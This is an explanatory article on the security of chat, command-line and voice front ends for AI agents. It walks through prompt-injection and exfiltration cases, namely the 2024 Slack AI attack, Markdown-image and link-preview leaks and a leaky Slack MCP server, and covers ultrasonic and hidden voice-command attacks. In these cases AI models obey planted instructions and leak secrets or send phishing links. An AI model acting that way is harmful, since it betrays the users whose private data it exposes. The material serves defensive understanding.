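# Security of conversational front ends for AI agents: workplace bots, copilots, chat widgets, command lines and voice

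## What a conversational front end passes to the model

A conversational front end is the chat, terminal or voice interface through which a person talks to an AI agent. Examples include Slack and Microsoft Teams bots, assistants inside office software, chat boxes on company websites, command-line coding tools and voice agents that answer telephones. Each one collects a request, passes it to a large language model along with whatever else the model might need, and shows or speaks the answer. Security problems arise mostly when the front end passes this material to the model, because much of it was often written by people who had no part in the request, and the model receives everything as a single stream of text or sound.

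An agent is a language model that can act for someone by calling tools such as search, email or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). The word has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses it more broadly for the whole system around the model. The model's context is everything it reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the request, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls.

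### One request, from the keyboard to the model

Suppose Marek wants to catch up on a thread in Slack, the workplace chat service. Two colleagues, Dana and Priya, have been discussing a supplier's late delivery, and Priya has attached the supplier's new price list. Marek mentions the company's bot, @helper, and asks it to summarise the thread.

Slack sends the bot's software a structured record. Slack's *app_mention event* page lists separate named fields for the sender's user ID, the workspace, the channel, the message text and a timestamp. The app can also check where the record came from. In Slack's documented procedure, Slack and the app share a secret. Slack joins a version number, the time and the raw request body, computes a keyed hash of them (a short fingerprint that only a holder of the secret can produce) and sends it with the request. The app repeats the computation and checks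 that the hashes match. It also drops any request whose timestamp is more than five minutes from its own clock, to prevent someone from recording a genuine request and replaying it later.

Because the hash covers the whole body, an outsider cannot swap Marek's user ID for the managing director's. The check proves that the record came from Slack and that Slack tied it to Marek's account, but not that Marek sent it himself.

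Messages in a thread also carry labels. Slack's *message event* page lists message subtypes, including one for messages that an integration posted, so before any model reads a message, Slack has recorded whether a person or software posted it.

A few lines of code can discard most of this. Slack's *AI Assistant* tutorial, which teaches developers to connect a Slack app to an OpenAI model, builds the model's input by joining strings. For a channel summary, the sample code fetches up to 50 messages and writes each one as a user ID, the word "says" and the text. It puts the system instructions (the developer's general instructions to the model) first, then a request for a summary, then the messages. For a thread, it leaves out the user IDs. It attributes any message that has a bot ID to the assistant and every other message to the user, whoever wrote it. The tutorial's text describes an interface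 that takes separate message objects with separate roles, but the sample code writes the role names into a single string.

An app along these lines that kept people's names and also read attachments would send the model something like this for Marek's request:

```
You are an assistant in a Slack workspace. Summarise threads when
asked. Dana says: Delivery has slipped to 14 May. Priya says: New
price list attached. PRICE LIST 2291. Hosting, 12 months, 8,400.
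Prices hold until the end of the month. Dana says: Can we afford
it? Marek says: @helper summarise this thread
```

The developer, the three colleagues and the supplier, who may not have a Slack account, all wrote parts of that string. Only the wording marks where Priya's message stops and the supplier's file begins, and such markers are easy to forge. Slack stores a mention as a user ID in angle brackets, and the sample code introduces a speaker in a channel summary the same way. If a colleague starts a new line with a mention of Dana and the word "says", that line looks exactly like one of Dana's.

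A teaching sample is limited evidence, and the model in this one has no tools to misuse. But its approach is the obvious way to write such an app, since a thread is text and the model takes text as input.

The same request could travel as a structured envelope. This one is a sketch, not a Slack format:

```
{
  "sender": {"user": "Marek", "checked": "Slack signature"},
  "task":   {"type": "summarise_thread"},
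  "sources": [
    {"kind": "message", "author": "Dana",
     "text": "Delivery has slipped to 14 May."},
    {"kind": "message", "author": "Priya",
     "text": "New price list attached."},
    {"kind": "file", "shared_by": "Priya", "author": "unknown",
     "text": "PRICE LIST 2291 ..."},
    {"kind": "message", "author": "Dana",
     "text": "Can we afford it?"}
  ],
  "tools": []
}
```

The sender comes from the signed record, and the task comes from a short list that the developer wrote in advance. Each source carries a provenance label, which records who or what supplied it and is kept outside the model's control. The label on the price list is incomplete because Slack records that Priya uploaded the file but not who wrote it. The label should therefore give the author as "unknown", and a careful program treats the contents as if a stranger wrote them.

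The envelope protects Marek only as far as code outside the model acts on it. Ordinary code can apply rules without understanding the thread. A summary needs no tools, so the list of tools is empty, and no sentence in the price list can add to it. But the model has to read the thread to summarise it, so the program turns the sources back into text, and the braces and labels become part of that text.

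### Why the model has no boundary between instruction and data

Prompt injection is text or sound that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the person talking to the model, and indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model reads for someone else, such as a price list in which the supplier has hidden a paragraph for any assistant that opens it. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. Microsoft (2025) points out that an attacker can hide the text by writing it in white on a white background or in Unicode characters that do not print. Instructions in a plain text file also work, and in principle an image or a recording could carry them too.

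Writers use the term prompt injection differently. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term, reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. Willison calls a user's own efforts to make a model misbehave jailbreaking, and complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. In a shared thread, even direct and indirect injection are harder to tell apart. Dana is a legitimate user of the bot, but when Marek asks for the summary, the model reads Dana's messages as content for Marek, so an instruction planted in them is an indirect injection by a colleague.

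Programmers have solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has no separate channel for instructions, so designers have no place to enforce the separation. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and David C would rather designers treated the model as an "inherently confusable deputy",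 a helper with real powers that a less trusted party might persuade it to misuse.

Model developers try to supply a boundary by wrapping each part of the context in role tags, which mark it as system instructions, a user's request or the output of a tool, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect these roles in the model's internal activations. They used identical web text in different tags so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then applied the probes to text whose tag and style disagreed, the probes classified it by its style. The model internally represents text that sounds like a user's command as a user's command, even when its tag marks it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data,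 the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Marek's labels probably help somewhat if the program writes them into the text. David C accepts that marking external content as data makes injection harder. But the marking only influences the model, without the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

### The perception layer

The literature on agent architecture has a name for the component that might build Marek's envelope. Krishnan (2025), in *AI Agents*, describes perception as the interface between an agent and its environment. In an agent that works with language, it interprets what the user typed, picks out the intent and the things mentioned, and converts loose text into a structured representation. (Voice assistants before language models worked in much this way, with a fixed set of intents and slots to fill.) Arunkumar,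 Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write perception as a function:

$$O_t = \Phi(S_t), \quad O_t \subset S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the full state of the environment at step $t$, $\Phi$ is the perception function, and $O_t$ is the part that the agent gets to observe. For the Slack bot, $S_t$ would be the whole workspace and $O_t$ the thread that the app fetched. The model then draws a plan $Z_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the observation and on the agent's memory $M_t$:

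$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model. No symbol in either formula records who supplied which piece of $O_t$. A program that glues strings together meets this definition just as well as one that builds an envelope, and Arunkumar and colleagues do in fact count "text based wrappers" as perception.

*Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a perception layer that comes closer to a security function. The layer interprets the input, validates it and standardises the task. Validation means authenticating the source, applying access rules and checking for threats before passing anything on. Standardisation maps differently phrased requests onto predefined task formats, so that later components handle one format instead of dozens. This is a reference design drawn from a literature review, and it has not been tested as a defence.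 It also allows a language model to interpret the input, which would leave the layer open to the same injections as the model behind it.

For security purposes, a perception layer is a component between the surface and the model that turns raw input into a cleaned, labelled and structured request. The surveys use the term for a function that every agent performs somehow. A perception layer is not a standard security control. David C's list of measures covers developer awareness, secure design, making injection harder, and monitoring, but does not include a perception layer. The Frontier Model Forum sorts controls by model, system, harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its prompts and tools) and tools. Parts of the perception layer's work fall under several of these categories, which may be partly why teams so often leave some of it undone.

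The layer has six jobs.

1. Identify the speaker. Slack's signature and user ID do this for Marek. A chat box on a public website or an incoming phone call starts with much less.
2. Label the sources. Labels also make it possible to apply a rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing a party's text, it should have no more privilege than that party. With the price list in its context, @helper would have the supplier's rights in the workspace, which is to say none.
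3. Normalise the characters. The layer removes or exposes characters that a model reads and a person cannot see, so that Marek and the model have the same thread in front of them. This does nothing about an instruction in plain words.
4. Reduce the request to a known type. Marek's sentence becomes "summarise_thread". That works while the menu is short, but much of the appeal of these agents is that they accept requests nobody put on a menu.
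5. Screen it. A classifier looks for signs of an attack. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence, because it lowers the odds of a successful attack without promising to catch every one. A deterministic defence rules out a particular attack by design. Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security, and it's easy to see why: an attacker who gets caught can rephrase and try again.
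6. Pass on only what is needed. Kemple, in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, advises developers to request the fewest permissions that will do, and describes a Slack search interface that returns only what the person asking may see. Slack's tutorial code is looser. If the app is not a member of the channel that it has to summarise, the code makes it join and then fetches the messages.

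Some of these jobs conflict with ordinary engineering goals. Kemple also recommends that an app keep a running summary of each thread and update it with every new message, since fetching the full history each time is slow and expensive. The advice is sensible on cost, but if a model writes the summary, the model becomes the only author of the text, and the labels on the original messages are lost unless the developer carries them over. An instruction that gets into an early summary could stay there long after the original message. The Frontier Model Forum describes this danger for agent memory in general.

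### The way back

Once the model has produced its summary, the display side of the front end has to show it to Marek safely. Vendors often list this output work together with protections for the model's input. Slack's guardrails for its own AI features include "context engineering", which is meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, as well as URL filtering and checks on the output's format. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a vendor can fix the display without changing what the model receives.

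Displaying an answer is a security matter because it can send data. Suppose the price list contains a hidden instruction to take something confidential from the thread, put it in a web address on the attacker's server, and include that address in the summary. If the model follows the instruction, any computer that requests the address sends the secret to the attacker, because the server logs each request. The attacker then needs something to make that request. The features that can carry data out, called exit routes, come in three main forms.

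In the simplest case, Marek clicks an innocent-looking link that hides the address. No click is needed if the front end displays the answer as a web page and the address belongs to an image, because the browser requests the image in order to draw it. Chat apps also fetch links automatically to preview them, which is called unfurling. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, quotes Slack's documentation, according to which Slack unfurls links by default, in messages from apps as well as from people. A developer can turn this off with two settings when the app posts its message, as Willison (2024) noted in a commentary on the post. These settings stop link previews from leaking data, but they don't prevent the prompt injection.

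A tool call is the most direct route, because an agent that can send email or write to a public code repository can send or publish the data itself. Microsoft also describes a variant in which the attacker can observe only whether the agent used a certain tool, which still leaks data one bit at a time. Where Microsoft can't rule out such harm by other means, it relies on user consent. For example, its Copilot assistant in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

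An agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can trick such an agent into fetching the private data and sending it out. Marek's bot meets all three conditions even though nobody gave it a tool, because it reads a private thread and an untrusted price list, and the preview can send data out.

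The idea is useful because a developer can stop the theft by removing any one of the three ingredients, even though no one can guarantee that a model will ignore the price list. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, adds that the task often makes one ingredient unavoidable, so the developer has to remove another. A bot that summarises threads must read what other people wrote, and a company's threads are private almost by definition, so the developer has to remove the bot's ability to send data out.

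Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, and they too usually did so by closing the route by which the data left. This option is weaker for people who assemble an agent from separate tools, since any tool that can make a web request could send data out and no single vendor sees the whole combination. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a flat rule against combining all three ingredients can make agents less useful. For example, such a rule could stop an email assistant from reading strangers' mail.

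The trifecta also covers only data theft, and other harms require fewer conditions. Microsoft mentions an agent that sends phishing links to colleagues from the user's own account, so the messages pass the usual checks for forged email. In UT Austin's opening example, a fake delivery notice contains hidden instructions for an agent to free up disk space by deleting as many files as it can. The attacker gets no data from this, so the attack doesn't need a way to send data out, only an agent that reads the email and has shell access.

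## Voice assistants and chatbots before language models, 2016 to 2023

Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, the voice assistants of the 2010s, were very thorough at one of the perception layer's jobs, classifying requests. Ordinary software can't act on a loosely worded sentence, so these assistants had to match every request to a known type before acting on it. They were much worse at identifying the speaker, and most of the attacks that researchers published between 2016 and 2022 exploited that weakness. An attacker could often issue commands in someone else's home, but only commands that a developer had already written.

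### One command through the old pipeline

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) traces the request "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride" from an Amazon Echo smart speaker to the ride-hailing company and back. The Echo listens for the wake word "Alexa" and then sends the recording to Amazon's servers.

Speech recognition turns sound into text. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes how a typical recogniser works. The recogniser filters out frequencies beyond the human voice and passages too quiet to be speech, cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds, and extracts the dominant frequencies from each frame. A statistical model matches these features to candidate texts, which the recogniser then ranks using grammar and neighbouring words.

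Intent classification comes next. Amazon calls third-party voice apps skills, and the word "Lyft" selects one of them. The skill's developer defines actions, called intents, and writes sample utterances for each one. These are templates for the ways people might ask for the action, and the platform uses them to match a sentence to an intent (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, 2018). Here the sentence matches the intent for requesting a ride.

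Slot filling then picks out the details. A slot is a blank in a template. If Lyft's template had a blank for the destination and the user added "to the airport", the result would look roughly like this (a sketch, not Amazon's format):

```
{"skill": "Lyft", "intent": "request_ride",
 "slots": {"destination": "the airport"}}
```

Finally, ordinary code on the skill's server, called a handler, runs for that intent. It finds a driver and returns a sentence for Alexa to read out.

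Suppose a user says "ask Lyft for a ride to the airport and forward my last invoice to this address". Lyft's developers never wrote an intent for forwarding invoices, so the platform might reject the sentence or match it to the ride request anyway. At worst, everything after "ride to" ends up in the destination slot, and the handler searches for a place by that name and finds none. The slot gives the same kind of protection as a parameterised query, because the handler treats its contents as data.

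The platforms did not force developers to keep requests this narrow. A skill could have a single default intent that received everything. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) built a slot that accepted any sentence by training it on meaningless sample values. Free text could therefore already reach a developer's server, but an unknown instruction had no effect there because the handler was ordinary code that ran only the actions its developer had written.

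### Hidden and inaudible commands

Speech recognisers and people rely on different features of a sound, and Carlini and colleagues used this difference to make commands that phones recognised and people mostly couldn't understand. In their black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the recogniser's internals. A program takes a recorded command and extracts the features that recognisers typically use. It then rebuilds a sound from those features alone, which discards much of what a human listener needs, and adds noise. The attacker adjusts the settings until the phone accepts the result and people can't make it out.

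The team played three such commands from about three metres away to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's recogniser. With background noise, the phones understood 60% of the obfuscated commands and 85% of the normal ones. Paid listeners understood 41% of the obfuscated commands and 81% of the normal ones. Results varied widely by command. The phones recognised the obfuscated "OK Google" 95% of the time, slightly more often than the normal version, while only 22% of listeners understood it. But 94% of listeners understood the obfuscated "Call 911", which the researchers had thought was unintelligible.

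A white-box attack on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx hid the words far better. Because the researchers knew the model's parameters, they could search for audio that it would match to the right sequence of speech sounds in as few frames as possible, much too fast for a person to follow. Sphinx recognised one command 82 times in 100 plays, while only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners captured the meaning of a command. But the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room, and the command took 32 hours to compute.

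Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands that people couldn't hear at all. The attacker plays a steady tone above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing, and varies its loudness to follow the waveform of a spoken command. If $m(t)$ is the command and $f_c$ is the frequency of the tone, called the carrier, the sound that reaches the microphone is

$$s_{in}(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

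A perfect microphone would turn this into an electrical signal of the same shape, and the filter behind it, which removes everything above the audible range, would leave nothing. Real microphones aren't perfectly linear. Their output also contains a squared term:

$$s_{out}(t) = A\,s_{in}(t) + B\,s_{in}^2(t)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants of the hardware. Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, the squared term works out as

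$$B\,s_{in}^2(t) = \frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}m^2(t) + \frac{B}{2}(1+m(t))^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The last part lies around twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it along with the original ultrasound. This leaves a constant, some distortion from $m^2(t)$, and $B\,m(t)$, which is the spoken command at its normal pitch. The filter can't block the command because the microphone recreates it before the signal reaches the filter.

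For example, a 2 kHz whistle on a 30 kHz carrier consists of three ultrasonic tones, at 28, 30 and 32 kHz. Squaring the signal produces tones at the differences between these frequencies, so the recording contains a 2 kHz tone and a weaker one at 4 kHz.

The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices and 7 speech recognition systems that the team tested, including iPhones, an Echo and an Audi car. Its range was 165 cm for the Echo and 175 cm for an iPhone 4s, but only a few centimetres for some other phones. An Apple Watch 20 cm from the ultrasonic speaker carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time against office noise but only 30% of the time against street noise. Other researchers soon extended the range. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal report that their attack worked every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time on an Echo at 2 metres. According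 to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a later attack with an array of speakers reached 7.6 metres.

Both attacks resemble invisible characters in a text message, because the machine receives something the person nearby does not. The targeted systems did not normalise their input. A better microphone could do much of this against DolphinAttack, and the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted that attack well. The DolphinAttack team also trained a classifier to tell the recreated commands from real recordings, and it got all 14 test samples right. The test was very small, and every sample was a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri".

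Identifying the speaker would also have helped, but the assistants did little of this. Siri checked for the owner's voice only in the wake phrase. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then played it 89 others. Thirty-five of them woke Siri, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake. The Echo accepted its wake word from anyone.

### Impostor skills and a speaker that obeyed itself

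If a voice assistant misheard a skill's name, an attacker could register a skill under the misheard name and receive requests meant for the real one, without using special sounds. Kumar and colleagues played Alexa 11,460 recordings of single words, 50 times each, and it transcribed 68.9% of them correctly. For 24 of the 188 words, it made the same mistake most of the time. It always misheard "boil", for example, usually as "boyle". In a developer's test environment, the attack worked at least once for 91.7% of the words with consistent errors.

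Alexa could also open the wrong skill when it recognized every word correctly, because it chose the longest skill name that matched the request. Zhang, Mi and colleagues note that a customer who said "open Capital One please" would get a skill named "Capital One Please", if someone had registered it. In their tests on ten skills, adding "please" to the name hijacked all ten on Alexa and none on Google Assistant. Google seemed to filter out such names, but the misspelling "plese" got past the filter in all ten cases. The team also published harmless skills with names similar to that of a popular sleep-sounds skill. More than 2,600 people opened them in a month, and some of the requests made sense only for the original skill.

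Once opened, a malicious skill could pretend to have closed or to be another skill. Alexa relied on the running skill to obey "stop", so a malicious one could answer "Goodbye", play a silent recording and keep listening. Google Assistant announced each new skill with a set phrase and a chime, which the researchers recorded and played from their own skill. Participants in the study couldn't tell the imitation from the real announcement.

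*Alexa versus Alexa* showed that the Echo obeyed commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker who spent about 25 seconds near the device could pair a phone with it over Bluetooth, without a PIN, and later play synthetic speech through the Echo. A remote version of the attack used a malicious radio station. Another flaw let the attacker stop the Echo from lowering its volume when it heard the wake word, which made long commands much more reliable. When the attack exploited this flaw, a third-generation Echo Dot switched off the lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen number in 11 of 15, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9 and bought something on Amazon in all 5.

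Alexa asked for confirmation before some of these actions, but the attacker only had to play the word "yes" about six seconds later. The confirmation added little protection because it arrived through the same unauthenticated channel as the request.

The attack's main limitation was that people could hear the commands. In tests in three households, everyone in the same room as the Echo noticed them, so a real attacker would have to wait until the room was empty. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. It had blocked the radio-station version by the time the attack became public, but the Bluetooth version still worked. Alexa could learn its users' voices by then, but Amazon didn't use this to restrict actions. Esposito and colleagues note that several known attacks could fool voice verification too.

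These attacks could only make Alexa perform actions from a fixed set. That limit didn't make the actions themselves safe, since they included unlocking a front door and making a purchase.

### Apps in Slack and Teams before language models

Workplace chat seems to have an advantage because people log in and every message carries an account name. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) examined how far Slack and Microsoft Teams could rely on those names once third-party apps were installed. By default, any member of a workspace could install an app, and the platforms did not notify other members.

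Both platforms controlled apps at two levels. An app first asked for broad permissions, such as reading messages in private channels or posting as a particular user. The platform then checked each request against narrower rules, for instance whether someone had added the app to the channel. The researchers found gaps between the two levels and built three kinds of attack.

- An app with permission to post as Marek could send a command in Marek's name to another app, which would treat it as Marek's own. In this way the researchers sent emails from a victim's account, retweeted links and merged code into a repository without the owner's approval.
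- An app could take over a command that belonged to another app. Typing "/zoom" might then start a meeting that the attacker had created.
- An app could read messages from private channels that it had no permission to see. It sent a user a link to the message and read the preview that Slack generated, as Chen and colleagues explain on the project's website.

Of 2,460 Slack apps, 61% were potentially open to commands from an impostor app, and 23% requested the permissions needed to send such commands. Of 1,304 Teams apps, 33% were potentially open to them. These figures are based on the apps' declared permissions and features, so they indicate potential exposure, not actual attacks. The researchers ran their attacks only in their own private workspaces. Slack and Microsoft confirmed the attacks but did not consider them vulnerabilities. Both companies regard a workspace as a trusted environment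 and expect administrators to control what people install.

That response is defensible for a company that vets its apps carefully, though the default settings didn't require vetting. Slack's signed records don't help either, because Slack signs the record of a message in the same way whether Marek typed it or an app posted it in his name.

### Raw prompts replace the pipeline

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months developers were connecting language models to search engines, documents and email. They no longer had to list intents or guess how people would phrase them, because a language model could handle almost any wording. It could also do tasks that nobody had defined in advance, such as comparing two contracts or drafting a reply to a complaint. Varied phrasing had been a problem for earlier voice assistants. In a survey by Zhang, Mi and colleagues, more than 85%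 of Echo and Google Home owners tended to use phrasings other than the standard command, and 28% had opened a skill they didn't want.

Several checks disappeared along with the menu of intents. The system no longer rejected requests that matched no intent. Outside text, such as a document the user wanted summarised, now went to the same model that decided what to do next, instead of sitting in a slot for a handler to look up. The model's behaviour was also open-ended, whereas a handler had run the same code each time. Tool calls restore something like slots, since the model has to fill in named fields, such as a recipient and a subject line, that ordinary code can check. But the model chooses the tool and fills in the fields after reading everything in its context, including any text an attacker put there.

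Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the consequences in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They hid instructions in a test web page that Microsoft's Bing Chat could read when it was open in the user's browser. Bing Chat then tried to get the user to reveal their real name and to pass it to the attacker through a link. The researchers also built an assistant with email tools on OpenAI's GPT-4. An incoming message could make it send the same malicious text to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. The paper did not measure success rates, so it shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. The attacker only had to write text that the assistant would read, without imitating a voice or registering a misleading name. The model received no label showing that the text came from a stranger.

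Almost immediately, images in the assistants' answers made leaks possible without a click. The models write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, which the chat page turns into formatted text, so a model could add an image by writing its address. In April 2023 the engineer Roman Samoilenko demonstrated this on ChatGPT's website. A hostile web page added hidden instructions to text that a visitor copied. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the answer included an image whose address carried part of the conversation to the attacker.

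Rehberger found that Bing Chat could leak data in the same way, and that the instructions could come from a web page, so nobody had to paste them. Microsoft fixed the leak in June 2023. When Rehberger, Greshake and Joseph Thacker tested Google's assistant Bard that autumn, it had some protection because its page loaded images only from Google's own domains. But Google lets anyone run small scripts on those domains, so the researchers sent the data to their own script there. The instructions came from a Google document that an attacker could share with the victim. Google fixed the leak within about a month, but OpenAI did not begin checking image addresses in ChatGPT until December 2023.

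## Slack and Teams bots, from 2023

The login in Slack or Teams identifies the person who asks a bot a question, but not the people whose writing goes into the answer. A workplace bot answers from what colleagues have posted, so anyone with an account can write text that the model will read. Once the bot also reads files and web pages, people without an account can too. The leaks that researchers demonstrated from 2023 on relied largely on ordinary features of the chat app, especially company-wide search and link previews.

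### What a bot reads, and with whose permissions

Mentioning a bot sends it a single message, but to answer, the bot usually needs the rest of the thread, some channel history, attached files or search results. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators from a firm that sells monitoring of AI products, lists what can reach Microsoft's agent through Teams and shared folders, including chat messages from guests and outside organisations, as well as comments, speaker notes and hidden text in Office files.

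A Slack app can read workspace content using its own permissions, called scopes. The scope `channels:history`, for example, lets an app read messages in public channels it has joined. Its access is the same whoever is asking, so a carelessly designed app with access to a private channel might summarise it for someone who isn't a member.

A bot can instead search with the permissions of the person asking. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) calls this permission inheritance. Slack checks access at each query, so if the user loses access to a document, the next answer won't draw on it. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, also inherits the user's permissions, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*.

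Permission inheritance keeps a bot from showing Marek the board's messages, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection through messages he can read. Every employee can usually read every public channel, so any colleague's public message may end up in the context when Marek asks a question, and the model might follow instructions in it.

### The Slack AI attack of August 2024

Slack AI, which answers questions about a workspace's messages, searched with the user's permissions. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how a colleague could use it to steal a secret from a channel they couldn't open.

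Suppose Marek has saved an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel with no other members. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel and stays its only member. Other people would find it only by searching.

The attacker posts one message there. It opens with the name of the key, so it is a good match for any search about that key. The rest instructs the model to answer with a fake error message and a link for logging in again, and to replace a dummy word in the link's address with the key. The attacker doesn't know the key and never gets into Marek's channel, so the attack relies on the model to make the substitution.

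Later Marek asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds his own message and the attacker's, and Slack AI puts both into the model's context. Marek sees the error message and the link. If he clicks, his browser sends the key to the attacker's server as part of the address.

The citations that Slack AI adds to its answers did not reliably expose the attacker in PromptArmor's demonstrations. In the first, the only citation pointed to the private channel that held the key. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results, so a suspicious user would have had trouble tracing the link. In the second, the victim asked for a summary of a manager's messages and instead got a phishing link, with a citation that led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

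PromptArmor reported the attack to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video had been posted to a public channel, which all members can search, and wrote, "This is intended behavior." Slack was right about public channels, but the key in the attack was in a private channel, and the public one held the attacker's instruction. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand how serious the problem was.

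PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) acknowledged that someone with an account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances", and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain what the patch changed. The patch could have altered the search, the way the model receives other people's messages, or only the display of links.

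Slack was right that the attack depended on particular circumstances. The attacker needed an account, and the victim had to ask a question that retrieved both messages and then click the link. PromptArmor did not report how often the attack worked. But it points out that companies such as Disney and Uber have had leaks through Slack, and this attack gave insiders a way to get data from channels they couldn't open. The attacker might not need to know which secret to ask for, since the test query also retrieved messages about other API keys.

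Attackers may also have no longer needed an account from the day PromptArmor reported the attack, when Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. PromptArmor had finished testing by then and only inferred that an outsider could hide instructions in a PDF, for example in white text, and wait for an employee to upload it. SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about files for its article *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* but got no answer.

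Slack failed in two ways. It had a record of who wrote each message and in which channel, but this information did not stop a stranger's message from directing an answer about Marek's private message. Its front end then displayed a link whose address the model had composed from private data.

### Link previews remove the click

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the key stayed inside Slack until the user clicked the link. If a bot posts its answer as an ordinary message, an automatic link preview can send the secret to the attacker before anyone reads the message or clicks the link.

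Rehberger had warned about this in 2023, after building a chatbot for Discord. Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots* includes server logs from 7 April 2023 that record automatic fetches from Discord, Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Teams. For Telegram and Signal, the logs show requests for longer and longer pieces of the same address, apparently because those apps fetched the link while Rehberger was still typing it. He also warned that a bot's answer could notify a whole channel if it included a mention such as @everyone, or trigger another bot if it included one of that bot's commands.

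In Slack, the request comes from Slack's own crawler, a program that visits links automatically, and not from the employee's computer or the machine that runs the agent. A commenter on Hacker News recommended network rules that block unexpected outgoing traffic from agents. Such rules wouldn't stop this leak, because the agent sends only a normal message to Slack. Slack runs the models behind its own AI features without outbound network access, but that wouldn't help if another part of Slack fetched the address that the model had written.

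In 2024, Rehberger described the two Slack settings that turn previews off. He also described how an attacker could use invisible characters to hide the stolen data in the link, so that a person looking at the message wouldn't notice the data.

A year later, the same flaw appeared in widely used software, a small program published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The program let agents read and post Slack messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and it left link previews on. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a test in which a user asked Claude to summarise a document and post the summary to the team. The document contained an instruction to read the latest message in another channel and post a link containing that message to a private channel. Slack's crawler then sent the message to Rehberger's server.

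With link previews on, any post by an agent could reach a stranger's server, even if the agent can post only in one private channel. A company might overlook this and let the agent post without asking for approval, since it expects only colleagues to see the posts.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the program two days later, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and left it unpatched, although people were downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Rehberger rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a critical score of 9.3.

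### Testing agents and apps in pairs

Whether a link leaks depends on both the agent and the chat app, because the agent's developer can turn previews off, and otherwise the app controls them. To find out which combinations leaked, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (February 2026) invited readers to test their own agents with links to a site that PromptArmor had set up. If the chat app fetched a preview, the site logged the request and the name that the fetching program gave, such as Slackbot. That name indicates the app but not the agent that wrote the message, so PromptArmor let visitors claim a log entry and state which agent they had used. Visitors could also report combinations that had produced no preview.

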